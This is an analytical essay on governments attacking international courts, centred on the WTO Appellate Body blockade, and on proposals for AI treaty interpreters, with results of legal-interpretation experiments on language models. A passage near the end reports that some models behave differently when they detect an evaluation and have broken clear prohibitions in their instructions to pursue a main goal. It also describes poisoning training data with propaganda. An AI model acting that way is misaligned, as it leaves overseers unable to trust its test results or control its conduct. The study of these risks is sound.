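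The European Court of Human Rights also made concessions to governments. In 2009 it ruled that Italy could not require crucifixes in state classrooms, and an outcry followed. A larger chamber reversed the ruling in 2011 by 15 votes to 2, leaving the question to Italy under the "margin of appreciation", the leeway the court allows national governments. *International Courts and Selective Restraint in Times of Backlash* (Yildiz and Yüksel, 2025) argues that the court shows this restraint selectively, on politically prominent issues. The Appellate Body had a similar tool in the deference clause for anti-dumping cases, but it never found that the clause protected zeroing. It also had no larger chamber that could openly correct a ruling.

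The EU's Court of Justice faced a direct challenge in October 2021, when Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. That month the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary body for judges in operation. Poland could veto appointments to the court, because EU governments choose its judges by common accord, but a judge stays until a successor takes over, so a veto would only have kept the existing judges in place. Poland could not leave the court's jurisdiction without leaving the EU, as Britain had done, and it received large sums from the EU.

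EU governments have occasionally acted together to correct their court. After it ruled in 1990 that men and women must receive equal occupational pensions, they agreed on a protocol at Maastricht that limited how far back claims could go. Unanimity was possible because the ruling threatened employers in every member state, whereas a WTO ruling that harmed one member usually helped another.

| Court | Who must agree to fill a seat | If they choose nobody | Outcome of the attack |
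|---|---|---|---|
| WTO Appellate Body | Every member | The seat is empty | No new appeals since December 2019 |
| SADC Tribunal | Every member | The seat is empty | Stopped taking cases in 2010 |
| NAFTA panels | All three governments, for the roster | There is no roster to draw from | Unused for about two decades, then repaired |
| EU Court of Justice | Every member | The old judge stays | Still working |
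| European Court of Human Rights | A majority of a parliamentary assembly | The old judge stays | Still working, with more deference |
| International Court of Justice | Majorities in the UN General Assembly and Security Council | The old judge stays | Still working, without general American consent |

These six cases are not a random sample, and the European courts had other protections. Still, the EU court is a useful comparison because governments must appoint its judges unanimously, as they must appoint Appellate Body members. A one-sentence rule letting members serve until replaced would have prevented the American blockade from emptying the Appellate Body, although a determined government might then have attacked its budget or ignored its rulings.

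### How rare these outcomes are

Governments made at least 28 formal attacks on 11 international judicial bodies between 1990 and the late 2010s, according to a count based on an extensive search of the scholarly literature. The count includes withdrawals, explicit and credible threats to leave, and concrete proposals to cut a court's powers. It excludes angry speeches, disobeyed rulings, and pressure from governments that never joined. Leaders who relied heavily on populist support launched 18 of the 28 attacks, and they left courts more often than they managed to reform them.

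The count covers only attacks, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that a particular court will be attacked or to prove that populism causes attacks. Populism fits the American case only in part, because the American vetoes began before Trump took office. Madsen's *Backlash against international courts* distinguishes pushback, which aims to influence a court's future rulings, from backlash, which leads to major reform or dismantles the court. American policy moved from pushback to backlash in 2017.

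Pollack (2022), in *International court curbing in Geneva*, calls the Appellate Body a "deviant case", since most courts have survived such attacks intact. Alter and colleagues add that when governments have revised the treaties behind international courts, they have mostly expanded the courts' powers. The WTO episode is therefore poor evidence that governments will usually destroy an interpreter they dislike, and better evidence of what one government can do when the rules let it.

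### Agents or trustees

Political scientists had argued for years about whether governments can control the courts they create. On one view, a court is the governments' agent, and they keep it in line by threatening to cut its budget or rewrite its mandate. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, argued that such threats are harder to use against a court and less effective, because a court is a trustee, which governments choose for its reputation and allow to decide independently. Governments want a judge whom their opponents will also believe, and opponents are less likely to believe a judge whom those governments can easily dismiss.

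*Trustee Courts and the Evolution of International Regimes* (Stone Sweet and Brunell, 2012) groups the WTO's tribunals with the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. According to *Trustee Courts and the Judicialization of International Regimes* (2022), a trustee court has compulsory jurisdiction and the authority to say what the law means, and states find it "virtually impossible, in practice" to reverse its important rulings. Judges can protect themselves further by developing the law in ways that most governments support, which makes it hard for opponents to form a coalition.

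Much of this held true at the WTO. Members never overrode a ruling, and 132 of them eventually asked for the Appellate Body to be restored. But majority support protects a court only where a majority decides, and at the WTO one government could keep the judges' seats empty. Trustee theory focused on how hard it was to reverse a judgment and gave too little weight to how easily a single government could do this.

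Agent theory did better on this point. Elsig and Pollack had already tested it on appointments to the Appellate Body in *Agents, trustees, and international courts* (2012), and later research cites their work as evidence that governments screen candidates to protect their interests. In *You're Fired! International Courts, Re-contracting, and the WTO Appellate Body* (2022), Zaccaria draws on 22 interviews with officials and experts to conclude that the Trump administration turned this power to select judges into a way of shutting the tribunal down.

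The agent model doesn't easily explain the judges' behavior, though. Ginsburg argues in *Bounded Discretion in International Judicial Lawmaking* that states' preferences limit how far international judges make law, which implies that judges who foresee punishment will hold back. The SADC judges nevertheless issued another contempt ruling against Zimbabwe a month before the summit that would decide their future. The Appellate Body extended its ban on zeroing in 2016, a few months after the United States had blocked Seung Wha Chang's reappointment. Alter and colleagues think the African judges expected lawyers and regional officials to support them. A former SADC judge gave them a simpler reason, that the farmer had won a remedy and "it needed to be enforced".

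The WTO's members did not dismiss their agent together either. Van Damme (2017), in *Application of the Judicial Trilemma to the WTO Dispute Settlement System*, observed that a limited number of them regarded the Appellate Body as an agent without all the powers of a court, while others wanted to preserve its authority. The governments were therefore fighting partly about which theory described the tribunal.

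### Two out of three

Dunoff and Pollack argue in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court can fully have at most two of three qualities: independence, accountability and transparency. They call judges accountable if governments decide whether to reappoint them, and a court transparent if outsiders can see how each judge voted. If a court has both qualities, a government can identify a judge who voted against it and refuse a second term, which makes judges less independent.

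The courts in the study differ in whether judges can be reappointed and whether their individual votes are public. Strasbourg judges publish their dissents but serve a single nine-year term, so governments cannot threaten to withhold reappointment. Luxembourg judges serve renewable six-year terms, but their court publishes one judgment without individual votes. The Appellate Body likewise combined renewable four-year terms with anonymous opinions. ICJ judges have renewable terms and public votes, which on this theory leaves them the most exposed to pressure from governments.

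The theory therefore predicts that anonymity would protect Appellate Body members, but it did not protect Chang, because the names of the three people who heard each appeal were public. The theory does explain why Washington attacked reappointment first. It explains less about the period after 2017, when Washington rejected every candidate regardless of their record. A single long term would have slowed the blockade but not prevented it.

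The former Appellate Body member Jennifer Hillman (2017), in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, agrees that independence should come first but suspects the three-way scheme leaves out other pressures on judges. The *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes similar doubts from Latin America. In Colombia and Venezuela, formal protections might not withstand determined governments or criminals, while courts in Costa Rica and Argentina gained some independence despite strong accountability. The ICJ is also a problem for the theory because its judges ruled against the United States even though they were exposed to pressure.

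### When governments gain from letting a court fill gaps

Economists have also asked whether governments should want a court that fills gaps in a treaty. Maggi and Staiger (2011), in *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*, observe that most WTO disputes seem to concern vague or missing provisions. Negotiators cannot foresee every situation, so they can write a rigid rule, leave governments free to act, or let a court decide case by case. In the model, the value of an active court depends on how accurately it can tell which policy would serve the governments best in each case.

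To be worth having, a court must decide cases more accurately than the best simple rule the governments could have written themselves, and by enough to cover the cost of litigation. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agreement does not mention a certain kind of import duty. In 80 percent of situations the duty costs the exporting country more than it brings the importing one, so banning it is best for the two together. In the other 20 percent, allowing it is best. A flat ban gives the better result 80 percent of the time without any court. If wrongly banning the duty and wrongly allowing it do equal harm, a court that judges each case must be right more than 80 percent of the time to improve on the ban. If the situations were split evenly, it would only have to be right more than half the time.

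*On the Role and Design of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade* (Maggi and Staiger, 2008) treats the wording of an agreement and the powers of its court as two parts of one decision. The WTO's negotiators did not match the two well, because they left gaps in the rules but told the Appellate Body not to add obligations.

Nobody has measured the Appellate Body's accuracy in the model's sense. The dispute over zeroing was about what the text meant, not which rule would have made the members better off overall.

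The model also adds the two governments' gains together, so the total doesn't show who loses. If a ruling makes the importing country lose 10 and the exporting country gain 30, it is accurate by this standard, but the importing country will still resent it unless it expects to win as often as it loses or receives something in return. The United States, the WTO's most frequent defendant, did not think the gains evened out. A more accurate court is a greater threat to a government defending a measure that benefits it at its partners' expense.

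## AI systems as interpreters: proposals and test results

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, is the closest proposal to an AI interpreter of treaties. It concerns governments' use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty that the government had designated. The agent's interpretation of the treaty would govern its own conduct but would not bind anyone else.

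### An agent that checks its own conduct

Suppose two countries promise not to let their AI agents break into each other's power grids, and an official in one country tells an agent to look for weaknesses in a foreign electricity company's software. The agent would first check whether the task, or any step towards it, raised an issue under the treaty. It would then find the relevant article and work through the plausible readings. If the text were unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. Finally, it would estimate the chance that its action was a breach and compare that with a level of "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could set. If the limit were 5 percent and the agent estimated 30 percent, it would refuse.

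The appeal of treaty-following AI agents is that governments would need to trust each other less. A government could order ordinary agents to break a promise, or the agents might break it unprompted because the breach served their government. Inspectors could detect this only by looking closely at secret systems. Inspectors would need less access if the agents refused such orders by design, although each side would still have to verify that the other was running the treaty-following version.

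Maas and Olasunkanmi think today's agents are too unreliable to interpret treaties, but expect better ones. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, an international law contest for students. The entries earned average to superior scores, though the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organization.

An agent that reads a treaty for its own guidance acts like a careful official rather than a judge. If one country's agent refuses to probe the electricity company and the other country's agent goes ahead with a similar task, the two governments have a dispute that neither agent's reading can settle. Maas and Olasunkanmi want independent human experts to keep final authority over such disputes. They suggest that states attach a special court or arbitral body to the treaty, which could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance to guide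 the agents. They acknowledge that governments might withdraw if this body drifted too far from their intentions, and they cite the Appellate Body as a warning about poor design. Their plan therefore leaves the problem of the final interpreter with another human tribunal.

Interpretations that an AI agent makes to guide its own government might also end up binding other states. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters take account of how the parties have applied their treaty. One agent could make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year. If those decisions counted as its government's practice, a state with many agents could gradually shift what the treaty meant without a ruling or a negotiation. Maas and Olasunkanmi see a possible benefit, since a large record of consistent practice would be hard to falsify, but they expect the idea to be contentious.

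The agents might not be neutral either. When several readings are defensible, a government will probably want its agent to choose a convenient one, as its lawyers already do. Two agents with the same text could then behave differently.

### Arbitrators and judges who use AI

Private parties have more freedom to let an AI system decide a dispute, because arbitration rests on their consent. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites Broyde and Mei's argument that American arbitration law already lets the parties to a contract choose an AI arbitrator.

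The consequences are less clear when an arbitrator uses AI without such an agreement. In April 2025, a man named LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in his dispute with the video game company Valve. He alleged that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write parts of it. The court dismissed the request that December on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether the allegation was true or would have justified setting aside the award.

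Some judges openly consult AI. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, asked language models what "landscaping" and "physically restrained" ordinarily mean. Newsom used the answers as an aid alongside dictionaries and decided for himself how to vote.

A few American lawyers would go further and replace judges with AI. Arbel and Hoffman reject that, partly because experiments have found people consider proceedings before human judges fairer. Their proposal would let each side submit a model's prediction as evidence if it disclosed the model, the version and the exact prompt. The other side could run its own query, and the judge would weigh both and give reasons that a higher court could review.

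### The hidden-term experiment

Arbel and Hoffman nevertheless have strong evidence that AI systems can work out what the parties to a contract agreed. Interpretations are usually hard to grade because no answer key exists, so Arbel and Hoffman made one. They took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, and described a dispute it would have settled. Readers then chose among four outcomes, one of which matched the hidden clause.

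One contract concerned a talent agency that had arranged a performance by a rapper. In the invented dispute, the rapper cancelled after a fall, and readers had to decide whether the agency still earned its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. The other two contracts concerned a law firm's fee after a client settled without the firm, and a tea company's duty to pay for bottles that its supplier had made because of a sales forecast.

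The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six AI models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

| Readers and task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Members of the public, three contracts | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, three contracts | 59% |
| Models, three contracts | 88% |
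| Models, same questions without the contracts | 68% |
| Models, 119 further contracts | 87% |
| Models, hidden clauses that followed the usual rule | 94% |
| Models, hidden clauses that reversed the usual rule | 60% |

Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the main question, while GLM 5.1, the weakest model, was right 70 percent of the time. Lawyers did slightly better than the public, but the difference could have been due to chance.

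A follow-up question tested whether readers had also understood the clause's details, such as what would make the agency lose its commission. The models answered both questions correctly 54 percent of the time, and people about 26 percent. On one follow-up, the models chose the wrong price in all 84 runs in which they had correctly answered that the tea company must pay. Most picked the contract price, which appeared prominently elsewhere in the document.

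Arbel and Hoffman estimate that general expectations about how such deals usually work explain about two-thirds of the models' success, and the wording of the particular contract explains the rest. When they withheld the contracts and gave the models only the titles, accuracy stayed about the same on the legal fee and the bottles but fell almost to the level of guessing on the concert.

Memorization does not explain the results on the 119 further contracts. GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6 finished training in August 2025, and they did just as well on the 112 contracts that companies filed after that.

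The gap between ordinary and unusual clauses is less certain, because Arbel and Hoffman had a model decide which clauses were unusual. But it fits the pattern of the errors, since all six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a convention. One let a licence holder pass its rights to anyone without asking the owner.

### What the score means for a treaty

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that researchers could use the same method on treaties. They also acknowledge that their experiment shows little about cases in which the parties disagreed about a term or did not want a court to supply it. This limit matters more for treaties than for most contracts.

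Every hidden clause recorded something the parties had agreed, but the negotiators of the Anti-Dumping Agreement never agreed about zeroing. A model could predict what trade agreements usually provide, but there would be no agreed answer to check the prediction against. The 88 percent figure therefore does not show how well an AI system would handle deliberate ambiguity. It also measures a different kind of accuracy from that in Maggi and Staiger's model, where accuracy depends on knowing which policy would serve both governments best.

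Governments also agree to unusual terms, such as Article 17.6(ii), the deference clause, which applies only to anti-dumping cases. An interpreter that favours usual practice might give such a clause too little effect, as the Appellate Body arguably did.

Appointing several models would help less than appointing several people might, because the models in the experiment tended to fail on the same contracts. The average correlation between any two models' errors was 0.54. All the models missed five of the clauses, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel of models lets the parties replicate and contest a result but does not independently verify it.

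### How much the wording of the question matters

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi tested models on five contested legal questions, each reworded 2,000 times. He concluded that the models' judgments depended heavily on how the question was phrased, how researchers extracted the answer and which model they used.

Arbel and Hoffman recalculated his results for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. They estimate that it would have changed its verdict in at most 3 percent of the rewordings in two of the five cases, 2 to 9 percent in a third, and 28 to 52 percent in the other two. They find this fairly reassuring because all five questions came from hard-fought appeals, but those are the kind of questions a final interpreter is meant to resolve.

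Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance claims. In one, a driver whose policy covered car "accessories" claimed for a navigation device that was damaged in an accident. The researchers asked each model whether the policy covered the claim, using nine different wordings. These ranged from a plain yes-or-no question to one asking whether the model disagreed with a negative statement. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim.

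That figure understates how well the better models did. Several of the 15 were very small, some had no training in following instructions, and the double negatives would confuse people too. All the models also had to answer without working through the problem first. GPT-4, a 2023 model and the best of the group, gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of the 138 claims.

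The researchers then compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same claims. With the most favorable wording, GPT-4's answers explained 60 percent of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered. They predicted the majority's verdict 83 percent of the time, whereas always answering "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time. The researchers consider an error rate of one in six too high for a tool that courts might use.

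Results like these become outdated quickly. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. In the hidden-term experiment, the newer models mostly gave the same answers however the researchers worded the question.

Some of the problem would remain even with better models, because the wording of a legal question can favor one side. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party tries different prompts until it gets the answer it wants. In the zeroing dispute, the United States would have asked whether the agreement prohibits the practice, while the exporting countries would have asked whether the agreement permits an authority to ignore some sales. Where the text is silent, a perfectly consistent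 reader could answer no to both questions. The governments would have to agree on the question before they could use the answer.

### Broad readers and narrow readers

Models also disagree with each other about what general rules require. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules taken from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Five open models, versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, judged whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule that an answer must show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

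The researchers measured disagreement as entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the answers, where *p* is the share of the models that give a particular answer. With five models, entropy is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

He and colleagues then gave the models 12 instructions adapted from legal practice, such as to read a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose, for interpreting the five most divisive rules. The instructions generally reduced disagreement but did not end it, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. WTO law already contains instructions of this sort in the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, but panels and the Appellate Body still used them to reach opposite readings of the same words.

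Without any instruction, all five models leaned towards broad readings. An interpreter with that tendency would be likely to find more obligations in a treaty, which is what the United States accused the Appellate Body of doing. Developers can adjust the tendency, but someone has to decide how broadly the system should read. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should stick closely to the text or give more weight to a law's purpose, and treat this as an explicit design decision. Governments that gave an AI system final authority over a treaty's meaning would be negotiating how it interprets as well as what the treaty says.

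In a mock war crimes appeal, apparently the experiment by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o followed precedent closely and was little affected by whether the defendant was sympathetic. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that law students behaved the same way but professional judges did not. In a separate study by Spamann and Klöhn, a legally irrelevant change in the defendant's identity moved the share of American federal judges who upheld a decision by 45 percentage points, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect.

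On that evidence, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, looks more impartial than the judges. But if nobody can overrule it, an AI system that follows precedent as closely as GPT-4o did could preserve its own early mistakes, as the dissenting member in 2019 thought the Appellate Body had done with its interpretation of "public body".

### National bias

A government about to accept an AI interpreter will want to know whether the system favors other countries. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, tested for national bias by asking 11 models about 21 disputes over who invented something. They ran the test in 12 languages in June 2026 and analyzed 75,896 answers. The models included GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small.

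Most answers acknowledged that several people had a claim, but the language of the question affected which names came up. When asked in Russian who invented the radio, the models mentioned Alexander Popov 85 percent of the time, compared with about half the time in other languages. Asking in Chinese raised mentions of Bi Sheng, an early Chinese printer, by 19 percentage points. Figures such as Bell and Newton appeared in nearly every answer in every language.

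After the researchers adjusted for answer length and other factors, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of a mention by about 80 percent. A claimant that would otherwise appear in half the answers would then appear in about 64 percent. The effect was weaker for more prominent claimants.

The study did not involve treaties, and a model that mentions Popov would not necessarily rule for Russia. But many treaties have equally authoritative versions in several languages. If the language of a question also affected how a model read a treaty, each side would want to choose the language. The pattern is worse for smaller countries, because models may overlook their claims unless somebody asks in the right language.

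Hiding the parties' names would probably not make an AI interpreter impartial. In *TRADEVERSE*, Banerjee and Dasgupta (2026) collected 1,170 trade concerns, which are complaints governments raised in WTO meetings, from between 1995 and 2026. They replaced every country's name and asked six models which member was defending itself. The models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code, identified the defending member 81 to 93 percent of the time, although 68 members appear as defendants.

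One of these concerns is China's complaint about Türkiye's tariffs on electric vehicles. A model can recognize a 40 percent additional duty on Chinese cars even without the word "Türkiye". The published records may also have been in its training data. All six models were substantially better at recognizing Western members than other members, which suggests that they have learned some countries' positions better. The experiment did not test whether that knowledge would affect a ruling.

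The developer's nationality and commercial interests could cause suspicion too. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that a company can steer a model through further training or hidden instructions, and that governments might trust a model built by another government even less. Publishing the instructions would help only if each side could verify that the system was using them.

Outsiders could also try to influence the system. In 2025 researchers found that the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts, was publishing up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to get them into AI training data. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. A government could similarly flood the internet with its preferred interpretation of a treaty. Restricting the interpreter to an authenticated set of documents would reduce this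 danger, but would not remove what the model had already learned in training.

### Testing an interpreter before signing

The parties to an agreement could try out an AI interpreter before they accept it. Arbel and Hoffman expect companies to write "Choice of Model" clauses, which name the model that will help fill gaps in a contract and specify how to question that model. Both sides could then run the draft contract through the model to see how it would fill each gap. If they disliked an answer, they could write a different term.

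This would remove many accidental gaps, but the remaining ones would be harder to interpret. If the parties saw the model's prediction and still wrote nothing, perhaps both accepted it, or perhaps one side disliked it but kept quiet to save the deal. In the second case, that side never really agreed to the model's answer.

A trial run is useful only if the model later reads the text the same way. Arbel and Hoffman think a clause that names a model without a version should cover the model's successors, unless the parties freeze the original. An update could change readings that governments had relied on, but freezing the model would also preserve its errors.

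Even the same version of a model might behave differently in a test than in a real dispute. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that some models adjust their behavior when they detect an evaluation. They add that models have broken clear prohibitions in their instructions when these conflicted with what the models treated as their main goal. Good behavior in a trial is therefore weaker evidence of how a model would decide a real dispute, though this does not show that a model would misread a treaty on purpose. Governments could use old disputes to make the trial more realistic, but models that can identify countries without their names may also recognize famous cases.

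The model's explanations would not fully solve this problem. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, whose experiments Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, asked models to identify rules of customary international law. The models correctly described the method, which requires evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires. But when the researchers pressed them on how they had reached their answers, the models turned out to have run a general literature search and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. A government that lost a case could receive a well-argued opinion that did not reflect how the system had reached its decision.

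Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest continuing the tests after a system is in use, by comparing a random sample of its legal judgments with those of a certified agent from a third party. Such checks could reveal that a system had changed or that somebody had tampered with it. They would be less likely to catch a misreading that both agents shared.

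## What the episode predicts for an AI final interpreter

No treaty yet gives an AI system final authority to interpret it, so forecasts have to start from what governments did when people held that authority. The table compares eight disputes in which a government objected to an interpreter.

| Case | Problem in the text | Who lost | Complaint | Lever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Silence over a known disagreement | United States | The tribunal banned a practice that nobody had agreed to ban | Veto on appointments | No new appeals since December 2019 |
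| Public body | Vague term | United States | The definition let state-owned firms escape | More evidence, then the same veto | The United States won on this point in 2019, but the definition stayed |
| Chinese tires | Clear 90-day limit, which the tribunal missed | China, though the United States objected | The tribunal ignored its own deadline | The same veto | Others offered to restate the limit, and the United States refused |
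| Metal tariffs | Unclear who judges the security exception | United States | No panel may review security decisions | Appeal into the void | The ruling does not bind |
| Stainless steel | Unclear whether one country's subsidy counts as another's | European Union | The panel's reasoning was unpersuasive | Appeal into the void | The ruling does not bind |
| Campbell's farm | General words about human rights | Zimbabwe | The Tribunal had no such mandate | Veto on judges | The Tribunal stopped taking cases in 2010 |
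| Nicaragua | Disputed limits on jurisdiction | United States | The judges misread those limits | End of general consent | The court continued without it |
| Prisoners' votes | General words about elections | United Kingdom | Foreign judges overrode Parliament | Reform proposals, without a veto | The court survived, and Britain made a small change |

Objecting governments used whatever powers the institution's rules gave them, regardless of the kind of fault in the text. The United States used the same veto over a silence, a vague term and a plain deadline. Britain, which had no veto, ended up complying in part. Even the European Union, which wants binding appeals, appealed when it lost to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear the case.

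All eight cases involve a government that chose to resist, so they cannot show how often governments resist. Most rulings provoke no such resistance. The six predictions below therefore assume a treaty that includes at least one powerful state and lasts long enough for the AI interpreter to make some burdensome rulings.

### Accuracy will not end charges of overreach

Losing governments will accuse an AI interpreter of inventing or erasing obligations even if it reads agreed terms better than any human judge. Accurate interpretation means finding what the parties agreed, but a treaty is sometimes silent on a point because they reached no agreement on it. Zeroing is the best example. Any ruling on such a point imposes an obligation that one side had refused or removes a protection that the other side thought it had.

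Arbel and Hoffman distinguish three reasons a contract may be silent on a point: the parties disagreed about it, chose not to draft a term, or overlooked it. Courts generally treat all three alike because they have no principled way to tell them apart. Arbel and Hoffman's hidden-term experiment did not test whether a model could distinguish them better than courts do.

A treaty could reduce the problem by limiting when the interpreter may fill gaps. When Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority among their models, they got no answer on 8 of 119 contracts. An AI interpreter could likewise return a question to the governments when they dispute what the treaty's silence means, which the Appellate Body could not do. The treaty could also provide that silence always favors the defendant. Such rules are the main reason this prediction could fail, because a losing government can hardly complain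 about invented obligations if the interpreter never fills a gap.

But the interpreter would still have to decide whether the text was silent. The Appellate Body's treatment of the deference clause in the zeroing cases shows how easily an interpreter can find a text clear. A complainant who lost because the interpreter found the text silent could also object that the treaty had covered the point.

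The prediction would fail if an AI interpreter ruled on, say, twenty points that the negotiators had left open because they disagreed, and nearly all the losing parties accepted the rulings as fair readings of the text.

### The fight will move to whatever needs everyone's consent

A government that cannot overturn a ruling will look for another decision it can block alone. The Appellate Body, the SADC Tribunal and NAFTA's panels all stopped working because one government could block the appointment of the people who decided cases. An AI interpreter has no seats to fill, but somebody has to approve new versions, pay for retraining, host the computers and certify that nobody has tampered with the system. If any of these decisions required unanimity, a government could block that instead of appointments.

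New versions look especially vulnerable to challenge, because developers withdraw old models. Under Arbel and Hoffman's default rule, a clause that names no version covers the model's successors, just as courts often read an undated reference to a technical standard as covering later editions. A court can impose that default on two companies, but two governments may have no court above the interpreter, and the loser could insist that it had accepted only the old model.

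Governments can also target a tribunal's funding, as the United States did in 2019 when it held up the WTO's budget over Appellate Body members' pay. Support staff can disappear quickly too. Pauwelyn and Pelc recount in *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?* that after the Appellate Body stopped working, the WTO dismantled its separate secretariat and froze the budget for both. Reviving the Appellate Body would now require a new legal staff as well as seven new members.

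Good drafting could prove this prediction wrong. A treaty could keep the current version running until the parties approved another, much as EU judges stay in office until their successors arrive. Governments sometimes learn from such failures, as they did when they repaired the North American roster. But drafters cannot remove every dependency. The developer might stop supporting the model, or the country where the computers are located might order the developer to stop.

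A treaty that required unanimous approval for every update would clearly test the prediction. The prediction would be wrong if the treaty's members kept approving updates on time after rulings that damaged a powerful state's interests.

### A power to correct that needs near-unanimity will relieve no pressure

The parties might reserve a power to overrule the AI by a near-unanimous vote. This would do little to calm a losing government, because the winner would have to vote to give up what it had just won. WTO members have never used their equivalent power under Article IX:2.

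The threshold may not have been the problem. The United States had few allies on zeroing and would probably have lost a simple majority vote too, so the WTO evidence cannot separate the effect of a high threshold from the effect of being outnumbered. Lowering the threshold would help a losing party whose view many others share, but one with few allies would still look for a veto.

Governments can reach near-unanimity to reverse a ruling that hurts all of them, as the EU court's pensions ruling did. An AI interpreter might also make mistakes that hurt everyone, such as a reading so strange that no government wanted it, and the parties would probably correct those. The prediction covers only rulings that leave somebody better off. Even a few near-unanimous reversals of such rulings, perhaps in exchange for concessions elsewhere, would be strong evidence against it.

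### Governments will hold back security questions

Governments will also try to keep security questions away from the interpreter, and an AI treaty may deal with little else. *Treaty-Following AI* lists things that leading AI states might agree to restrict, including AI agents that attack critical infrastructure, break into important national data networks, support coups or carry out AI research too fast for people to control. The security exception is a peripheral part of the WTO agreements, which are mainly about trade, but a similar exception in an AI treaty could cover most of the text.

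A government also risks exposing secrets when it defends itself in a dispute. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a "security-transparency tradeoff", in which the monitoring that would prove a state's compliance may reveal sensitive information. In the WTO's security cases, Russia gave few details of the emergency it claimed, and the United States was late in claiming one.

Arms control is the best reason to doubt this prediction, since governments have accepted limits on their weapons and let foreign inspectors in. But they have often kept control over what the limits mean. The United States and Russia, for example, sent questions about New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty, to a joint commission in which neither could outvote the other. That history suggests governments might accept an AI system as an adviser to such a commission before they accepted it as a judge.

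The prediction would be wrong if the leading AI powers signed a treaty on military or frontier AI with a final interpreter and no self-judging exception, and then obeyed a ruling that hurt one of them.

### Suspicion will fall on whoever trains the model

A government that distrusts a ruling may ask who shaped it. At the WTO, asking this meant looking beyond the people who signed the reports to the staff who helped write them. Governments had created the legal staff in the 1980s, starting with three lawyers, partly to restrain panels that got the law wrong. Pauwelyn and Pelc count more than ninety staff by the time of their study, with as many as a dozen assigned to a single dispute. The staff proposed panelists, wrote an "issues paper" before the adjudicators first met on the case, and drafted questions and rulings.

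In December 2019 the Appellate Body's chair called for its staff director, who had held the post since 2006, to resign. The chair argued that the director "sought to guide appellate body members toward rulings that coincide with his views". Pauwelyn and Pelc link the staff's influence to longer proceedings, broader rulings and more reliance on precedent, all of which the United States had complained about.

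The developer of an AI interpreter would have more influence than these lawyers did, because the interpreter would issue its rulings without a human adjudicator. The developer would also have a home country and commercial interests. Under a treaty that limits AI, the developer might own some of the models that the interpreter had to judge.

The WTO evidence is weaker than the chair's accusation suggests. Pauwelyn and Pelc acknowledge that governments had voiced "scarcely any explicit criticism" of the staff. A published reply to them, *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, says that their analysis of writing style reveals nothing about how the staff and the adjudicators deliberated. In 2019 the United States asked why the tribunal had felt free to depart from the agreements, but it was Pauwelyn who offered the staff as part of the answer, in a blog post that year,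 *The Role of the Secretariat in WTO Dispute Settlement*. In November 2026, Trade β Blog described the Secretariat as under increasing pressure, but over matters such as public information.

The mechanism is more convincing than the precedent. This prediction would be wrong if losing governments spent years attacking an AI interpreter's reasoning but never its developer, even when the developer was from a rival country.

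### Willing states will rebuild without the strongest one

When a powerful state disables an interpreter or leaves, the governments that still want one can agree to use a substitute among themselves. Some WTO members did this with the MPIA about four months after the Appellate Body lost its quorum. The WTO reports that at the DSB's November 2026 meeting, several governments urged others to join the MPIA.

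Southern Africa is a counterexample, because Zimbabwe's partners did not set up their own tribunal and several signed up to a weaker one instead. Governments that joined a tribunal without much enthusiasm may not try to replace it if they lose it.

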